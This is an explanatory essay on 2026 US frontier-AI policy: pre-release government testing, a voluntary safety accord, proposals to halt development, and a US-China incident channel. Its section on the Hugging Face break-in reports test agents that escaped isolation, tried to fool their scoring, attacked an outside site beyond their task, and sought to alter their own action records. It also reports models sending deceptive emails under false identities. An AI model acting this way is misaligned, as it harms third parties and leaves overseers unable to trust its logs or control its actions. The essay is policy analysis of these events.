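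It also weakens the case for relying on chip controls. If a rival can learn from the answers of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, it needs less computing to catch up, and the November rule limits only the computing it can rent. AI companies can check customers' identities, limit unusual patterns of use and hide the model's reasoning, but each measure also inconveniences honest customers and researchers. The surest defence is to keep the most capable models from the public, but that gives up the widespread adoption that the White House wants.

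## Testing before release and calls for a halt in the United States, 2026

The White House had favoured light regulation since January 2025, but in spring 2026 it began to want the government to test frontier models before release. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could exploit software flaws on its own. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. The company instead gave a handful of partners access through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme.

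Advocates of speed had argued that early rules rest on guesses about which systems will prove dangerous. That argument was weaker in the case of Mythos, because officials could see what the model did to real software, including software that banks and government agencies used. A private company was also deciding who could use the best available tool to protect themselves. An administration that cared little about AI safety in general still had national security reasons to want a say in that decision.

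In May the US testing institute, CAISI, announced that leading American companies would submit models before release. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the national security taskforce that CAISI oversees runs tests for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government evaluations under pressure after Mythos.

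The White House was also drafting an executive order. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text with a limit of 30 days.

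### How Executive Order 14409 works

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the development of classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
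2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
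5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order gives officials no authority to require a licence or clearance.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't set how long partners have access before the public does, so the public may wait much longer than a month.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA was to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Testing was useful even without a power to block releases, because it gave defenders time to fix flaws the model could exploit.

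### The August framework

Officials presented the detailed framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't make clear what either term means. It excludes open-weight models and places no restrictions on them after release. Officials from several agencies review the model, and companies must keep it in a high-security environment and keep detailed records of who uses it.

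The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part in the White House framework for testing AI models. Only participants received the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings.

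Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Although a voluntary American scheme could not have compelled Alibaba or DeepSeek to take part, it could have invited American developers of open models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some of those developers have mixed feelings about being left out. They avoid a review, but customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

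### What 30 days cost

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 21 per cent in 30 days. If trusted partners then had the model to themselves for another 60 days, the public would wait 90 days in all, the same length as the review that the May draft allowed.

The company loses a month's revenue from the new model, and a rival that refuses the review may reach customers first. But research need not slow down, since the company can work on its next model during the review.

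Under the framework, a company's employees would have only limited access to the model during the review, according to Axios. This could slow development, because developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. If a new model let researchers work 20 per cent faster than the old one, 30 days without it would set them back the equivalent of five days' work at the faster pace. That delay is modest, and the restriction would also limit what an untested model can do inside the company.

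Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This avoids wasting tests on unfinished versions, but a company may already have used the model internally for months by then.

### Objections and the case for a voluntary scheme

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The overlap is only partial, because the order shares the work of setting the standard among three agencies, but none of the three is independent of the security services and the White House. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings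 and cleared staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time.

The Federation also wants public criteria for trusted partners. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model first can repair its systems before its competitors do. Without criteria, a company the government turns down can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked political connections. Allied governments also don't know whether they qualify.

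A third weakness is that the order's classified tests cover only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but posed no threat to computers would not count as covered under them. CAISI's May agreements include biology and chemistry, and the framework's undefined "national security risks" may be broader than the order, but outsiders can't tell whether the two sets of tests work together.

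On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum, including the progressive group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it to write a law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency, rather than the security services, to run the oversight.

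The voluntary scheme's main advantage is speed. The administration went from an order to a working framework in two months, without a vote in Congress. The European Union took much longer to write its code of practice. Officials can also change the tests quickly as models improve. Companies may be more willing to hand over a valuable model when the government promises confidentiality and claims no power over the release.

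There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, as the Canadian institute recognised when it advised withholding test questions. The 28 organisations also accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. But the reasons for keeping tests secret don't explain why the government should hide its procedures or its criteria for partners. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official gave a weaker reason for secrecy, saying that the government need not "broadcast" information just because it is unclassified.

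Critics also doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that in July, before the framework was ready, the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 and had begun deciding who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, but a company that wants government contracts may find such a request hard to refuse. Such informal pressure can delay a dangerous model, but the developer has no published test to pass and no obvious way to appeal.

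### The break-in at Hugging Face

The order mainly addressed the danger of criminals or hostile states using a powerful model. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own agents caused the harm during a test the company was running.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

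Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to fool the scoring software, and hundreds of others joined them. About 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, which investigators and safety staff rely on.

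The investigation had unusual access but also limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI defined the scope and could remove confidential information from the report. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It didn't examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The findings are therefore good evidence of the scale of the attack and the agents' immediate aims, but weaker evidence of what in the models' training led to the behaviour. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, in which researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's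 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Other incidents soon made it harder to treat the attack as one company's mistake. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during tests. In Meta's case, a contractor had accidentally given the model internet access by setting up the test incorrectly. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests that July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it is now building stronger network controls. Government testing can therefore also cause harm if the testers don't contain the model well.

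The incidents moved the American debate from AI security towards AI safety. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. The incidents also exposed a gap in the government's scheme. A review shortly before release comes too late to prevent an attack by a model that its developer is still testing, and it never happens if the developer keeps the model for internal use.

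### The September accord

Trump responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to prevent unauthorised hacking. They also promised to hire independent auditors and to have a board committee at each company review progress. The accord has no penalties, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

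The accord covers conduct inside a company, which the June order largely does not address. Its value depends on what the auditors can see and whether anyone acts on their findings. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines help outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not how good the audit is.

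Jensen Huang of Nvidia said after the signing that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Events at OpenAI suggest that speed and safety can conflict. The New York Times reported that the company had ignored employees' security warnings months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had called for faster testing. Stronger checks would have taken time, though they might have saved the company far more trouble later.

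The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on the day of the accord Trump also told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were soon reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A testing body that answers to political staff may find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

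### Calls for a halt

Others wanted development to stop. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI.

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have to define it before anyone has built it. A list of precursor traits gives inspectors something to look for, but it may cover systems that people already use. The magazine Reason made this objection in the headline of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It also reported that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That ban would leave most uses of AI alone, but developers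 already use AI to write code and run experiments, so the law would have to specify how much of the work of building AI a model may do.

On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to the Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The warnings help show that the companies knew of a risk, but it is much harder to prove that a particular future model will cause harm, or that a state court should settle the matter for a whole industry.

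California's own suit, filed against OpenAI four days later, has a narrower basis. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court can judge a past attack more easily than a forecast. If the state wins, other companies will have a financial reason to contain their agents. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and no payment could make up for a large enough disaster.

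On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

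These employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not, so their worries deserve attention, though a news report can't show how widespread those worries are. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but as Anthropic pointed out, it doesn't make a model safe. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began inside a company.

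In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55 per cent of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good, and 73 per cent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People who favour slowing development do not necessarily support a complete halt.

### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

Opponents of these proposals usually reply that an American halt would not bind China. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep up their present pace. If American developers stopped for a year, the Chinese would catch up after seven months and be five months ahead by the end. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best Chinese model would then have a time horizon about 2.6 times as long as the best American one. American companies could resume, but they would be behind, and the United States would have given up its best chance to influence how others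 use the technology.

Supporters of a halt can question the assumption that Chinese developers would keep up their current pace. Those developers have far fewer chips than American ones, and some of their progress comes from studying or copying American models. If Chinese progress slowed by half when the Americans stopped, China would need 14 months to catch up, and a one-year halt would leave the United States still slightly ahead. Nobody knows how much Chinese progress would slow, and Chinese developers would have a strong incentive to use the halt to catch up.

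Supporters of a halt can also answer that a lead does little good if the leader can't control its own systems. American AI agents attacked Hugging Face without help from a foreign state. If the next such attack might hit a power grid, stopping could make Americans safer even if China carried on. Opponents can reply that a Chinese model might cause the same disaster, and that an American halt would not prevent it. A halt that both countries accepted and could verify would avoid this problem, which is why some campaigners want a treaty.

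The objection that a halt would help China is strong against a long general halt by one country, but weak against delaying a model because of a specific, demonstrated fault. The United States could lose its lead if it stopped all frontier training for a year. Holding back one model until its developer can reliably contain it would set the country back much less, and a model that attacks computers without permission is of little use in competing with China.

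### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence must follow.

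They recommend reforming institutions and call societal resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or failure and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. In cybersecurity, resilience measures would include repairing flaws faster, keeping backups and training hospital staff to work while their computers are down. These measures help whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese open-weight model or no AI at all. They don't require a rival's consent, and they hardly slow AI developers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly organisations change, a few months' lead in capability also matters less than those who raise the objection about China assume.

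But resilience takes time to build, and attackers with a new model may not wait. Suppose a hospital needs 45 days to repair a flaw, and attackers start using it the day a model is released. If the hospital learns of the flaw 30 days before the release, it is exposed for 15 days instead of 45. The review before release and the clearinghouse can thus aid resilience even though neither can stop a model. Repairs do less against dangers that don't depend on a software flaw, such as a new virus, which a country would need vaccines, medical supplies and enough hospital beds to handle. A delay before release may be worth more against those dangers, because defences take longer to prepare.

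## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

A country can test its own models and repair its own software on its own, but it may not find out that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model unless somebody there tells it. American and Chinese officials only began to arrange for such warnings in 2026.

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but they set up no way to check compliance.

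### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society argues that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and other infrastructure stayed exposed. That worry gave China its own reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

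China was the first to officially announce a dialogue. The following Tuesday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. This confirmed earlier remarks by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* notes that the US government had issued no similar statement and that China had given no date. The White House's account of the first day, reproduced in Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi; The new vision of building a constructive China-U.S. relationship*, dealt mainly with trade, fentanyl and the Strait of Hormuz.

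Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result of the summit "a mutually useful ambiguity" because each government could describe it as it preferred. Trump told reporters that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip controls. Trump also said that Xi had brought up American cyberattacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too".

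### Washington, September 2026

By September, senior officials were leading the dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent and Greer during trade talks in New York on 20 September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

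Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

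| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |

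The White House and Chinese government texts agree on the substance, so the September result is firmer than the one in May. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to call it "AI". Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, presumably because officials counted the New York talks as the first.

Neither list includes a limit on AI models, a testing requirement or a right to inspect. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

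### What the incident channel is for

Tsinghua CISS warns that governments could mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July although no person had ordered it. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen a large, coordinated attack from American computers.

A warning helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose Chinese officials detect such an attack and think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is an accident. They expect the United States to report 80 per cent of real accidents, but also to pass off 20 per cent of its deliberate attacks as accidents. A warning would then raise their estimate to 63 per cent, and the absence of one would lower it to about 10 per cent. If they thought the United States was as likely to send a warning after a deliberate attack as after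 an accident, a warning would not change their estimate.

The channel could therefore make silence look more suspicious. A clear threshold would reduce this danger, because nobody would expect a warning about an incident below it. But Berkowitz reports that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent has since spoken of "serious incidents" involving a country's own models. That could include the attack on Hugging Face, or only attacks that cross a border or endanger lives. It is also unclear whether China would have to report a crime that someone in a third country committed with a Chinese open-weight model, and China might not know about such a crime.

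The two governments have not announced who will staff the channel. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which should help in a crisis. But they are economic officials who also negotiate tariffs, and to handle a warning at night, the governments would need someone on duty who understood both AI and cyberattacks. The United States has a centre that handles nuclear and missile notifications around the clock, under a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union.

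The published texts also do not require a country that sends a warning to shut down the model, identify the flaw or share its records. If it describes the flaw, the other country can protect its networks, but its hackers could also exploit the flaw elsewhere. Officials could reduce this risk by first sending only what the other country needs to stop the attack, such as the addresses of the computers involved.

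Governments may also be reluctant to admit an accident. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, proposes a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The hotline should encourage early warnings. But although a government can promise not to blame the other government, it could hardly promise that victims wouldn't sue the developer, as California has sued OpenAI.

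### Earlier hotlines

Journalists compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was originally a teleprinter link, and operators tested it every hour. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Soviet leaders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

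Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. The two countries agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American diplomats tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

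Chinese officials may not answer until their leaders have decided what to say. They have also used silence as a protest. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

A government should be more willing to answer a call warning it about AI than these calls, because the warning concerns a danger to its own computers. In 2001 and 2023, the Americans wanted to discuss a confrontation in which China had its own grievance.

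The more likely failure is that nobody sends the warning. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. A government that loses control of an AI agent would have more reason to keep quiet than the Soviet Union did, because it might reasonably hope that nobody will trace the attack back to it.

Nuclear agreements also defined what governments had to report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. After Chernobyl, an international convention listed the information a country should provide about a reactor accident, including its time, place and likely cause. American and Chinese officials could draw up a similar list for AI without revealing how either country builds its models. They could also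 copy the hourly tests, which would soon show whether the other side was answering.

### Bessent's case for competing and cooperating

On 10 November 2026 Bessent made the clearest official argument that the two countries can compete and cooperate at the same time. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that they would have to show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. The text of his remarks appears in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

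According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command of the technology, and set up the direct channel for warnings. None of these measures would slow American developers much or give China any chips, so Bessent's plan avoids most of the conflict between speed, cooperation and security.

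Testing will be the hardest of the three to carry out. Rival states can safely share testing methods but not dangerous test questions. The White House had still not published its own testing framework in September, so American officials would have to either show Beijing procedures they had kept from the public or speak only in general terms.

Bessent had sounded much less cooperative earlier in the year. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). These statements are consistent with his speech, since a country can try to win and still want to hear about accidents. But an official who believes losing would be worse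 than anything else will probably reject any cooperation that could cause the United States to lose its lead.

In September Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In New Delhi, his adviser Michael Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI. The channel is compatible with that position because it gives no international body authority over American companies.

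Xi spoke more favourably of joint action. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Neither leader proposed a specific rule, so it is hard to tell how far apart they are. Xi would commit China to more than Trump committed the United States only if he accepted outside checks on Chinese laboratories.

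### Shenzhen, November 2026

The US government released its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent's department had helped write it. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

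The leaders still met and discussed AI despite a new restriction on technology, which is some evidence for Bessent's view. But this was an easy test, because China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies and wanted it to go well. China may also still retaliate. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip rule and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations.

It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. In his New York speech, Bessent said that the two countries were currently establishing the dialogue and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's reported comments after the trip mention a separate session.

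The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised exchange, as IANS had interpreted the American text in September. If so, the exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent reported a definition of an incident, staff for the channel or a date for a first test.

The trade talks made more visible progress. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which the leaders had also agreed to set up that year, had first met by video on 13 November. Its agricultural working group was to meet soon. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. That trust might extend to AI, but officials could also keep choosing to work on farm trade because it is easier.

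### The reported agreement on military AI

The most important AI result of the Shenzhen meeting is known only from Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account of the meeting, published by Xinhua, included Xi's general remark about human control but did not mention a military agreement. Bessent did not say that anyone had signed a text.

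Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. If a general ordered an attack and 500 drones then chose their own targets, the first version would forbid this because no human decided whom to kill, while the second would allow it because a human launched the operation.

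Even the narrower promise could be useful, because it would rule out letting software start a war after misreading a radar signal. It also extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other large operations, which are more common. But both governments included the 2024 statement in their accounts, so an American official could quote China's own account if China denied it. China can still say that Xi never made the promise in the military agreement.

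Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an army could change the setting during a war. Even an army that requires approval may give its operators only seconds for each target, so they approve almost everything.

A day after Bessent's interview, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

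The UN process is much slower than an understanding between two presidents, and at the current pace the time horizon of the best models would grow about a hundredfold in those two years. But the experts drafting a text have to define "involved", including whether a person must approve each target or only the whole operation. The UN rules could also cover many other countries that might build or buy such weapons. If Trump and Xi do agree, their governments could help by proposing a common definition in Geneva.

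### Do the talks serve security or delay?

Some former American officials think talks are worth having even if they produce no agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu says talks show Americans where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it has succeeded or failed. She also wants the United States to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

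Chu's argument should persuade Americans who think that only China gains from talks. But it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. If they expect the Americans to use the meetings to look for weaknesses, they are unlikely to tell them about a model that got out of control. The two governments could partly avoid this problem by keeping the incident channel separate from the wider dialogue and limiting it to facts about a current emergency.

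Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, goes further in DigiChina's collection, proposing that Washington at least consider including China in shared efforts to use models such as Mythos for defence. This could protect software that both countries use, and it would address the fear of exclusion that Lee describes. But a model used to find and repair flaws could also be used to find flaws to attack. The United States could instead run the model itself and send China the repairs, though China would then have to trust that it was receiving all of them.

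Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) that talks between working-level officials and between militaries could make stability more durable. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese state media and commentators who suspect American motives. They believe that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expect tighter American controls whatever the talks produce.

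Sceptics in Washington expect little from the talks. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis of the May summit by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. This may be true, but the two countries could still use a channel for warnings, since such channels are meant for rivals whose conflicts continue.

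Talks do more harm if a government delays protecting itself to keep them going. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Officials feared that sanctions would disrupt a trade deal. Trump also suggested that his commerce secretary delayed action over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the administration released the November chip rule just before a summit, which suggests that it did not always delay such measures to protect talks.

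In all three cases the United States weighed security measures against its whole relationship with China, including trade, and the AI talks were only a small part of that relationship. The AI channel is also at risk because Bessent and He negotiate on tariffs as well as AI, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and China suspends contacts as it did in 2022, the two governments could lose the channel just when they are most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.
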